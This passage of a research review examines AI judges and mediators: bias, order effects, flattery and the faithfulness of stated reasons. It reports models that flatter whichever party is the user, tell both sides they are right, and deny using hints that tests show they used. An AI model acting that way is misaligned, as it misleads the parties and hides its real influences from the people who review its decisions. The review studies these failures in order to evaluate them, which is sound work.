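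When a model's sentences depended on the defendant's sex, women usually got lighter ones. Defendants with rural household registration tended to get heavier ones. Earlier studies had found both patterns in human decisions. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learning from past judgments learn the prejudices in them as well as the law.

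More inconsistent models showed fewer statistically significant biases, and raising the temperature also reduced the number. Random variation makes a consistent tilt harder to detect, so an evaluator who only counts significant biases will reward a system for being erratic. Among the models tested, newer ones were no fairer, but most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the results are a poor guide to the best current systems.

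### Sympathy and the law

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran this kind of comparison with 31 American federal judges, who were given an appeal based on an actual war crimes case. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. They also varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction or counted against it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and ran each of the four versions 25 times.

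The contrast is sharpest where the precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 for the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 100 per cent of the time for the unsympathetic one. Only about eight judges read each version, so these percentages are imprecise, but sympathy had a statistically significant effect across the experiment. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so only the comparison between versions revealed its effect. In a later experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, 91 law students behaved much more like GPT-4o.

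GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, which together ran to about 200,000 words. Posner and Saran also concede that a judge might take remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent, which would make it relevant. *Judge AI* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that they tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o into behaving more like the human judges.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident is owed $750,000 for pain and other non-economic harm, but Kansas law would cap this at $250,000 and Nebraska law would not. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Some judges had to follow a firm rule, which was to use the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard, which in this case pointed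 to the state where both parties lived. The experimenters also varied which party was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, so changing the sympathetic party never changed its decision. The judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran aren't certain the looser standard had only one right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

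They also report that sympathy did not influence the judges this time, but the data are too limited to support that conclusion. In their regression, judges applied the cap about 21 percentage points more often when the defendant was the sympathetic party, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −9 to 52 points. That interval is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

The judges did seem to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, when the law called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran think the judges may have been trying to do justice to someone with terrible injuries. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner observed that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

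That is a fair challenge to the idea that following the law exactly makes a better judge, but it is a weaker excuse for a failure of neutrality. A judge who refuses to cap damages for any badly injured person disobeys the law without favouring one victim over another, while a judge who lifts the cap for the paramedic and applies it to the drug dealer is not neutral. Judges can also object to a law while still following it. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* column, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says she follows binding law even when she dislikes the result, and might add a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider.

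### Who goes first, and who tells the story

The order of the parties' arguments, which neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested, affects models more than likeability seems to. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models write arguments for each side of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, then asked 20 model set-ups to decide them. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up.

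Suttle and Lillis compare these reversal rates with how often each set-up gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments. Those frequencies have to be converted first, because a model that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time can disagree with itself in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of pairs of runs. One set-up of Gemini 3.1 Pro was that consistent, so its 11 per cent of reversals may be ordinary variation. One set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, which allows for disagreement in at most 6 per cent of pairs, but it reversed itself in 18 per cent of trials. For that model the order almost certainly mattered, unless the arguments themselves made it much less stable.

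Three of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured the party in the first position, and five consistently favoured the party in the second. These were hard cases, and order should matter less in clear ones.

LLM judges, which evaluators use to score other systems, are also sensitive to the order of the options. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared pairs of summaries. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs. An evaluator can run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. An AI adjudicator could also run both orders and pass the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

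Models also tend to side with whoever is talking to them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) described each of 60 disputes, over matters such as overhanging trees and dirty dishes, in two paragraphs, one from each side's point of view. Every prompt included both paragraphs. They changed only which one the user called "my side" and which came first, then averaged the results over the two orders.

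Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also did so on average, but it leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Calling a position "mine" instead of "theirs" raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of agreeing with it by 9.3 on average, enough to turn a 1 per cent chance of agreement into a 99 per cent one.

Related work finds the same tendency when a model is given only one account. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives the example of a juror who hid a conflict of interest and then pressured the other jurors. A model condemned the juror's conduct when asked to evaluate the account as a narrator's, but was less critical when the same words came from the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree with a mistaken opinion more often when it begins "I believe" than when it begins "They believe".

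An AI mediator is especially exposed to this because it may talk to each party separately. It could tell the tenant that keeping the deposit was outrageous, then tell the landlord that keeping it was reasonable. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this "moral sycophancy" and tests for it by giving a model both sides of one conflict, each told as the user's own story, and checking whether it finds neither user at fault. The same check would work on a mediator. Parties who have each been told they are right will probably be harder to bring to a settlement.

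Telling a model to be fair is an unreliable way to remove bias. When Christian and Mazor instructed GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became significantly biased against the user. Hiding which party was the user worked better. Christian and Mazor had a copy of each model read about "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "me" and "them", then gave the copy's answer to the original model, whose decisions became much less partial. But GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83 per cent of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't, so some of the bias came back. For adjudication, it is simpler to let the blinded copy decide.

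### When equal treatment favours the stronger party

Suppose the landlord owns 200 apartments and employs a lawyer, while the tenant has never been in a dispute. A system that reads both submissions with equal care will still tend to favour whoever argues better. Suttle and Lillis measured this effect by randomly assigning stronger and weaker models to argue each side, so that neither had the better cases overall. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

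A low figure isn't always a good sign. Some small models seemed hard to sway in these trials but readily changed their decisions when given only one side, which suggests that they couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse and were deciding partly at random.

Some of the advantage came from making good arguments, which should win. When a model argued against a copy of itself that also had a summary of the arguments from the real case, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Giving the tenant a list of relevant arguments might therefore help only a little against a skilled lawyer.

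In mediation, the weaker party can lose by accepting too little. In the earlier example, a hearing was worth $810 to a tenant with an 80 per cent chance of recovering $1,200, and would cost the landlord $1,110. Suppose the tenant has never heard of the rule on ordinary wear and guesses the chance at 20 per cent. A hearing then seems worth only 0.2 × 1,200 − 150 = $90. A mediator that learned both sides' limits and proposed the midpoint would suggest $600. Both would accept, and the tenant would get $210 less than the $810 a hearing was worth. The risk is greater with AI mediators because they tend to propose terms themselves.

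The mediator could explain the rule on ordinary wear to both parties, which is equal treatment even though only the tenant learns anything. The landlord may complain that the mediator has taken sides. An evaluator can test that complaint by reversing which party needs the help. If the landlord is the one who doesn't know that the law allows a deduction for the burned counter, the mediator should explain that too. A system that only ever helps tenants is acting as the tenant's adviser instead of applying one policy of helping whichever party is uninformed.

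Under the same test, a mediator may help actively, such as by asking the quieter party more questions or suggesting independent advice before anyone signs, but it may not draft one side's negotiating strategy while working for both. Information can't remove every inequality. A tenant who needs $600 by Friday to pay the next landlord may settle for that amount while knowing exactly what the claim is worth. The mediator can make sure the tenant understands the choice, or point out that the landlord could pay the undisputed part now, but it can't give the tenant the means to wait.

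### When one side owns the system

Posner suggested in his lecture that private arbitration may adopt AI before courts do. In private schemes, the party that writes the contract often chooses who will decide disputes under it. A landlords' association could buy a model, write its instructions, and name the resulting platform in every lease.

If the instructions tell the system to resolve any doubt about damage in the landlord's favour, the swap test could miss this. Every tenant faces the same instruction, so changing a tenant's name or grammar makes no difference, and the system gets a perfect score for ignoring irrelevant facts. It might also give both sides the same word limit and time to reply.

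To detect this bias, an evaluator needs case files whose correct outcomes independent lawyers have agreed on, and must count the errors against each side separately. Consider a hypothetical test with 100 sound tenant claims and 100 unsound ones. With the association's instructions, the system wrongly refuses 20 of the sound claims and wrongly grants 2 of the unsound ones. Without them, it wrongly refuses 9 and wrongly grants 8, so the instructions have shifted errors onto tenants.

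An owner can also get this result through its choice of model or the order in which it presents the parties. The association might try ten models and buy the one that rejects the most claims. It might also learn that its model tends to favour the party in one position, and always put the landlord there. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, Mistral Small chose the party it read about first only 35 per cent of the time, so a landlord would want to go second. Comparing the system with and without its instructions would reveal neither method, because neither depends on the instructions. Counting errors by side could reveal both, and reversing the order would reveal the second.

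Experience gives a large landlord a subtler advantage, even on a platform it doesn't own. After 200 disputes, it knows which phrases and photographs have worked, while each tenant is new to the process and has to guess. Publishing past decisions would narrow the gap only if tenants had time to read them.

Courts generally disqualify a judge who has a financial interest in a case without asking whether it would change the decision, partly because nobody could find out. An evaluator can rerun an AI system to check for such an effect, but the results cover only the version tested, and the owner can change the instructions the next day. A tenant who loses to a landlord can't check which version decided the case. Passing every test is therefore not enough reason to let a system decide its owner's disputes. If landlords pay for the platform, someone independent of them should control its instructions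 and repeat the tests whenever the model or instructions change.

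## Respect and reasons

A system can handle both sides' evidence even-handedly and still send the loser an insulting letter. Researchers usually measure respect by asking people how they were treated. In a widely used scale by the psychologist Jason Colquitt, people say whether the decision-maker was polite, treated them with dignity, and refrained from improper remarks. Language models should do well on such questions, since they are almost always polite.

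Philosophers often mean something more demanding by "respect". Stephen Darwall uses "recognition respect" for giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. Rainer Forst argues that people have a basic right to justification, so anyone with power over them owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject. An adjudicator might be curt with the tenant throughout a hearing and then explain why the photographs don't rebut the claim about the kitchen counter. The tenant would have received a justification but would still rate that adjudicator poorly in a survey. The tenant would give a good rating to the warm letter from a system that never opened the photographs, even though the letter didn't justify the decision.

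### Whether a machine can justify itself to anyone

Sceptics think a machine can't show recognition respect, because it has no view of the tenant as a person and nobody can hold it to account. On this view, a machine's explanation may give the tenant useful information, as an error message does, but the machine isn't answering to the tenant.

The opposing view is that the duty to justify a decision belongs to the court or company, which can meet it through a machine just as it can through a printed form. To meet it, the court or company must give true reasons, let the tenant challenge them, and change the award if the challenge succeeds. None of these requirements depends on the machine's attitudes. A rule that barred women from testifying would be disrespectful even if a kind clerk applied it, which suggests that a procedure can be respectful or insulting regardless of how the official applying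 it feels.

The institutional view seems more convincing for deposit claims, since the clerk who signs a form letter may never have thought about the recipient either. But it holds only if the institution answers for its reasons. If the tenant objects that the letter misdescribes the photographs, and a program replies with the same letter, nobody has justified the decision. The sceptics' case is also stronger when someone mainly wants another person to acknowledge a wrong.

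### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases each. In these cases, computers turned people down for loans, promotions or cheap car insurance, moved them off overbooked flights, or froze their bank accounts. The title quotes a participant who complained that a decision ignored a man's actual ability. Others found it impersonal for a machine to decide at all, or felt there was no "sense of negotiation", and one called the computer "rude".

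Much of this objection was to the grounds of the decision, which a human could have used too. In one case, the insurer told a driver, Sarah, that a similar customer, Claire, had later had an accident. A human underwriter who judged Sarah by Claire's record would be open to the same complaint. Participants were more comfortable when the system relied on someone's own past, such as an applicant's existing debts. An AI adjudicator can avoid this part of the objection by deciding from the tenant's photographs instead of from how often similar tenants burn counters, but that won't satisfy people who object to a machine deciding at all.

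Binns and colleagues then ran two online surveys, but these couldn't measure respect well. Some of Colquitt's questions had confused people in a trial run, particularly those on "interactional justice", the researchers' term for dignified and respectful treatment. The researchers thought this was partly because the questions were too specific to humans to ask about a computer, and left them out.

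Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) measured interactional fairness in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. In their online experiment, 264 people rated the same legal decision after being told that it came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the AI's decision significantly less fair, both procedurally and interactionally, and the joint decision about as fair as the human's.

Because the decision was the same, the lower ratings must come from what people believed about its source. A polite letter to the tenant could therefore be rated less respectful if it came from a machine, and a human's name at the bottom could restore the rating. The finding about human-AI decisions is less certain than the finding about AI alone. If the three groups were equal, each had 88 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The study could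 easily have missed a smaller penalty for involving an AI. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in overall fairness ratings with a far larger sample, so the pattern is probably real.

Whether the human-AI decision deserved its higher rating depends on what people meant by respect. If they meant politeness, it did not, because nobody treated the parties more politely. But a human may be answerable for the decision, as the institutional view of respect requires, and that could justify the rating if people meant respect in that sense.

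### A reason about your own case

Reasons are the part of respect that designers can most easily change. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read official letters refusing three requests: a refugee's to move closer to his sister, a mother's for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's for admission to a master's program. Some participants got letters signed "Meyer", while others got letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

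The researchers also randomly varied the reasons. The table shows what each letter added to the daycare refusal. It also shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how appropriately the applicants in all three stories had been treated.

| What the letter added | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.22 | 2.65 | 0.57 |
| An empty reason: the decision follows the applicable regulations | 3.64 | 2.90 | 0.74 |
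| The general rule: places depend on capacity at the chosen centres | 3.69 | 3.15 | 0.54 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result: choosing centres further away | 4.08 | 3.79 | 0.29 |
| The rule, and the cause: the chosen centres are full | 4.13 | 3.91 | 0.22 |

(An appendix to the study appears to swap the machine's scores in the last two rows. The order here matches the study's main results.)

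Giving the cause of the refusal raised the machine's score by 1.26 points and the human's by 0.91, which narrowed the gap between them but didn't close it in these pooled ratings. A machine that explained the refusal scored higher than a human who explained nothing. This fits with Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which an interpretable decision seemed fairer whoever made it.

Even the best letters scored around the middle of the scale, perhaps because every letter was a refusal. The empty reason told the applicant nothing, but it also raised ratings, by 0.42 points for the human and 0.25 for the machine. An agency could therefore raise its ratings a little by adding one such sentence to every letter. In the university case, a human's empty reason scored about as well as a specific one and better than the general rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the length of the university's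 rule may have put people off.

Reasons also made the refusal seem fairer. When a human explained the refusal, ratings of the outcome rose from 3.22 to 3.94. Across the whole sample, ratings of outcome and treatment were strongly correlated (0.88), so it is hard to tell whether people thought the explanation showed respect or came to agree that there was no daycare place available.

Explaining what would have changed the result can help people decide what to do next. One of Binns and colleagues' participants approved of a lender that refused a loan but told the applicant how much less to borrow. A deposit platform could similarly tell the tenant that a dated photograph of the counter would have won the other $500, which would help with the next apartment, or with an appeal if the photograph exists. In the German experiment, a letter told the refugee that he could have moved if his relative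 in Hamburg were his wife or child rather than his sister. Participants rated this letter at least as fair as any other, even though he could do nothing with the information.

Participants in these experiments could not check whether the reasons were true. Binns and colleagues deliberately set that question aside, and in the German study the reasons were part of the story participants were given. The results therefore show how reasons come across to people, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the reasons are true.

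### A good reason and the real one

Suppose the tenant does have a photograph of the counter, but it is blurred. The landlord's submission arrives on a law firm's letterhead, and the system rules against returning the $500. When the evaluator removes the letterhead and reruns the case several times, the tenant usually wins. The table gives three true sentences that the system could put in its letter.

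| Sentence in the letter | What it has going for it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| You clearly took great care of the apartment. | It pleases the tenant. | Ask the tenant. |
| The repair invoice is itemised, and the photograph is too blurred to rule out a burn. | It is legally adequate. | Ask a lawyer whether the evidence supports it. |
| The landlord's letter came from a law firm. | It made the difference. | Remove the letterhead and rerun the case. |

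A lawyer reading the file would probably accept the sentence about the invoice and never suspect the letterhead. Legal review often works this way. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains that American law makes government agencies give reasons on a written record so that judges can review expert decisions without redoing the experts' work. When judges examine the substance, they often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. Some legal systems require even less of machines. Henning and Langenbach note that German administrative law makes an exception to the duty to give reasons when decisions are automated, although reasons improved the machine's ratings most.

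Someone could argue that the real cause doesn't matter as long as the stated reason is good. Judges' opinions are justifications, and nobody expects them to describe everything that went through the judge's mind. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy for the defendant, though it evidently affected their decisions. If the blurred photograph justifies refusing the $500, the tenant has lost nothing the law guarantees.

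That argument works only when the law allows just one answer. In a close case, there are respectable reasons for either result, and the letterhead determines which reasons the tenant receives. The tenant can't appeal against the letterhead's influence if the letter explaining the decision doesn't mention it. The stated reason is also a poor guide for future tenants, who may take sharper photographs and still lose to a law firm.

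### Whether models' reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many current models write a "chain of thought", intermediate text leading to the answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers call it faithful when it reflects what produced that answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model follows the hint and whether its text mentions doing so.

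The results cast doubt on the reasons models state for their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing hints that tests showed they had used. *Lie to Me* (2026) treats such cases as evidence of a structural gap between the reasoning a model reports and what actually influences its answer, not just as occasional lapses.

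Other tests change or remove the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. They asked for an answer without reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. In the deposit case, an evaluator could insert the false statement that the tenant took the photograph a year before moving out. If the award stays the same, it may not have depended on that step, though the model may also have detected the mistake and disregarded it.

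*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites contrary evidence from Emmons and colleagues and from Sydney Von Arx, who found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model probably needs its reasoning to add up deductions for twelve damaged items, with a different allowance for wear on each, but may not need it to decide whether one photograph shows a burn. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The reasoning may therefore be least informative in the small, simple disputes that online platforms handle most often, although nobody seems to have tested this on real claims.

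The parties will usually see a letter and not the chain of thought, so the real reason can also be lost between the two. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this second gap in open-weight models, where the thinking text and the final answer can differ in what they disclose. In the Shenzhen courts, the model drafts the reasons only after the judge's preliminary decision, so the draft can't have produced that decision. It can match the judge's real grounds only if the judge supplies them or corrects the draft. Judges who ask clerks to write up their decisions have the same problem, but a clerk can ask what persuaded the judge.

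An evaluator can measure the gap by extending the swap test for neutrality to the system's stated reasons. If adding the law firm's letterhead reliably changes the winner in 20 of 200 files, and the reasons mention the firm in only one of those 20, the system has disclosed the influence 5% of the time. Getting it to disclose more would help the losing parties appeal, but the better remedy is to remove the letterhead before the file reaches the model.

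This test detects only the influences that somebody thinks to vary. If changing the letterhead, the order of the parties or the tenant's grammar doesn't change the decision, the stated reason becomes more believable, but an influence nobody tested may still have decided the case.

### Flattery and respect ratings

An AI system can easily raise users' ratings of respect without treating anyone better, because people like to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of a model telling users this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (October 2025).

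They first measured how often this happens by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, the community had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

In the first of two experiments on people, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the second, 800 participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

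The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were after flattery than after criticism, on scales of about seven points.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
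| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The questions about moral trust, which included whether the model was considerate, genuine and full of goodwill, are close to the questions about judges in Tyler's surveys. A dispute platform could therefore improve its scores for respect and trust by agreeing with whoever fills in the survey, which is one reason to be wary of training a system on satisfaction ratings. Participants also called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so flattery could raise a platform's reputation for neutrality as well.

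The experiments compared praise only with condemnation, so they can't show how much each contributed to the difference. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition, partly because people tended to interpret neutral replies as agreement. In the conversations about real conflicts, the critical model told people they were wrong whether or not they were, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misleads, since outside readers had already judged the writer to be at fault.

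*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Science, added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but flattery affected their judgment of the conflict about equally in both cases. Labeling a mediator's messages as machine-written might therefore lower its ratings without protecting the parties from its flattery.

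When the researchers rewrote the same replies in the warm voice of a close friend, participants' views of who was right hardly changed. A kind tone therefore need not mislead anyone if the content stays the same, but training a model to sound kinder can change the content. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

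### Two parties, one dispute

A chatbot that advises one person can flatter that person indefinitely, but an AI mediator that flatters each party in private makes a settlement harder to reach.

The earlier settlement example shows how much harder. The tenant claims $1,200, and a hearing would cost each side $150. Let t be the tenant's estimate of the chance of winning the full amount, and l the landlord's estimate of the same chance. Leaving the reference aside, the tenant will accept no less than 1,200t − 150, and the landlord will pay no more than 1,200l + 150. A deal is possible only if

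1,200t − 150 ≤ 1,200l + 150, or t − l ≤ 0.25.

When both put the tenant's chance of winning at 80 per cent, both would accept any payment from $810 to $1,110. Suppose that after separate conversations with a flattering mediator, the tenant's estimate rises to 95 per cent and the landlord's falls to 60. The tenant now wants at least $990, and the landlord will pay at most $870. The mediator has prevented a settlement that would have saved them $300 between them, yet both may still rate it highly for understanding their position.

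These estimates are invented. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured whether people felt morally in the right, and someone can feel wronged while expecting to lose in court. But participants also became less willing to apologise or put things right, which would make settlement harder even if nobody's estimate changed.

Current models do tell both sides what they want to hear. Alek Klem and Uwe Peters, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models both sides of 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. DeepSeek's model found neither side at fault in 82.3 per cent of the conflicts through the programming interface that developers use, but in only 43.0 per cent on its consumer website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. The models had to give a one-word verdict, which left no room for a careful answer, but the differences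 are large enough that an evaluator has to test the mediator the parties will actually use, not just the model inside it.

A model can take sides without giving a verdict. In *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier study of eight models, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models accepted the user's framing of a personal problem in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for humans. A landlord might ask a mediator how to make a careless tenant see sense. A reply that helped the landlord word the next message would accept that the tenant was careless, which is what the two sides disagree about.

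A mediator can still say encouraging things to both parties if those things are true. In the version of the case where the tenant has a photograph of the floor but none of the counter, the tenant has the better evidence on the floor and the landlord has the better evidence on the counter, and the mediator can tell both of them so. One way to check for flattery is to have an independent reader compare the mediator's private messages to each side and judge whether both sets could be true.

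An adjudicator has less room to flatter, since the award will disappoint at least one side. It can still flatter both parties while the case is open, and a platform that surveys them then will collect high ratings because each expects to win. Surveying them after the award, and reporting winners and losers separately, would make the inflated ratings harder to hide. Reasons matter most to the losing tenant. Suppose a letter explains that the photographs prove the floor was only scuffed and that none of them shows the counter, so the tenant will get back $700 instead of $1,200. It may score lower than a flattering letter, but the tenant can check its reasons and appeal if they are wrong.

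## How AI mediators are evaluated

Researchers judge AI mediators mainly by whether the parties reach an agreement. Many also measure the process, such as how angry the messages are or how quickly the mediator steps in, but mostly because they expect these to affect the agreement. Hardly any ask whether the mediator gave both parties a hearing or treated them even-handedly.

Real mediations are usually confidential, so most of these studies have language models play the disputants. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park et al., 2026) simulates conflicts in eight fields, from consumer sales to international disputes. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials. Two Chinese projects started from real cases. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) presents AgentMediation, which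 replays 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li et al., 2026) uses models to reconstruct the dialogue of 972 cases from published books on mediation. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 1,661 model-written conversations in which people from different countries clash over values.

Fewer studies involve people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had human sellers argue with an AI buyer. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) compared how well an AI and professional mediators prepared students for a negotiation. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) used real quarrels from Reddit, but relied on a model to predict how the users would respond to a mediator.

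The table shows what each study measured. "Joint gains" means the total benefit to the parties, such as the $400 in the earlier settlement example.

| Study | Agreement | Joint gains | Emotion | Legality | Satisfaction | Process fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, SoCRATES | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, ProMediate | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
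| Chen and colleagues, AgentMediation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Wei and colleagues, ProMediConv | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, CC-Mediation | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hale and Gratch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bergen and Kraus | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Rating AgentMediation and the Reddit study as "partial" on process fairness is generous. AgentMediation includes a small comparison by legal experts. The Reddit study uses a list of principles that may include fairness, but the result is a single overall score.

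### Closing the gap between the parties

In SoCRATES, each simulated disputant has a private goal, a fallback if talks fail, and 100 points divided among the topics in dispute according to how much each one matters. The mediator sees the background and the conversation but not this private information. Yun and colleagues ran each candidate scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if the disputants never settled. This left 40 hard scenarios, which they then varied, for example by making the disputants more emotional or adding a third disputant, for a total of 600 runs per mediator.

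An LLM judge rates the parties' agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the average into a consensus score between 0 and 1. All three of the benchmark's metrics come from this score. Intervention timeliness is how soon the mediator speaks after consensus drops by at least 0.1. An immediate response earns 100 points, and each turn of delay costs 10. Intervention effectiveness is the share of the remaining disagreement that disappears by five turns after the mediator speaks. Consensus gain compares the end of the conversation with the end of the same scenario without a mediator:

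consensus gain = (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed) × 100,

where S_med is the final consensus score with the mediator and S_unmed the score without one. If the disputants reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) × 100, or about 33. The mediator has closed a third of the gap. Moving them from 0.7 to 0.8 would also score 33, because less disagreement was left to resolve.

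The formula doesn't account for which party made concessions. Suppose one mediator explains the rule on ordinary wear to the landlord and tenant, and the landlord then raises the offer and the tenant asks for a little less. Another mediator keeps telling the tenant that hearings are exhausting and landlords usually win, until the tenant concedes nearly everything. If the judge gives both conversations a 0.6, both mediators score 33. If the second tenant then signs a settlement for $200, when a hearing was worth $810, the second mediator's score rises to 100.

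SoCRATES already provides most of the data an evaluator would need to notice when one party gives up much more than the other. Its judge records each party's position throughout the conversation, and the 100 points show how much each topic matters to that party. An evaluator could report, for example, that the tenant gave up topics worth 60 points and the landlord gave up topics worth 5. A lopsided result isn't necessarily unfair, since a party with a weak case should usually give up more. To test for unfairness, the evaluator could make one disputant more accommodating without changing the facts and check whether that disputant gives up more.

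The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average consensus gain of 34.4, meaning it closed about a third of the gap. The only commercial models among the eight tested were smaller ones, so the strongest current systems may do better. Speaking up quickly didn't help much by itself. The two models with the highest timeliness (84.6 each) had consensus gains of only 19.9 and 15.7, and one of them, Qwen3-30B, left the parties to sales disputes further apart than they would have been without it. On average, however, sales disputes were the easiest, with a gain of 41.3, compared with 16.6 for conflicts inside organisations. A deposit claim is probably more like a sales dispute.

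The consensus score seems to measure agreement well. Two experts rated 1,844 excerpts, and the LLM judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.82. Scores from ProMediate's older method, which rates every topic after every turn, correlated at only 0.37 on the same excerpts.

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that good mediation also involves procedural fairness, party satisfaction, restored trust and emotional repair, but they measure none of these because they depend on how the parties feel, which is harder to validate. That is a good reason to be wary of scoring perceived fairness in a simulation, where nobody has feelings to report, but a weaker reason to leave out whether the process was actually fair. A transcript shows whether the mediator asked both parties what they wanted, passed on one side's argument but not the other's, or pressed a party who had already said no.

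ProMediate comes closer to measuring the mediator's conduct. GPT-4.1 rates each intervention from 1 to 5 on how well it deals with misunderstandings, emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. Liu and colleagues call the average "mediator intelligence". They found a correlation of 0.01 between this score and whether consensus started to rise faster in the five turns after the intervention.

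They take this as support for the theory that the quality of a negotiation's process is separate from its results. They also suggest that a skilled mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open before anyone can resolve it. If so, a mediator who encouraged the tenant to mention the missing reference would get a lower consensus score if it were measured soon afterwards. However, the intelligence ratings averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 in every main condition, so there may have been too few bad interventions to reveal a relationship. A trend over five turns is also a noisy measure.

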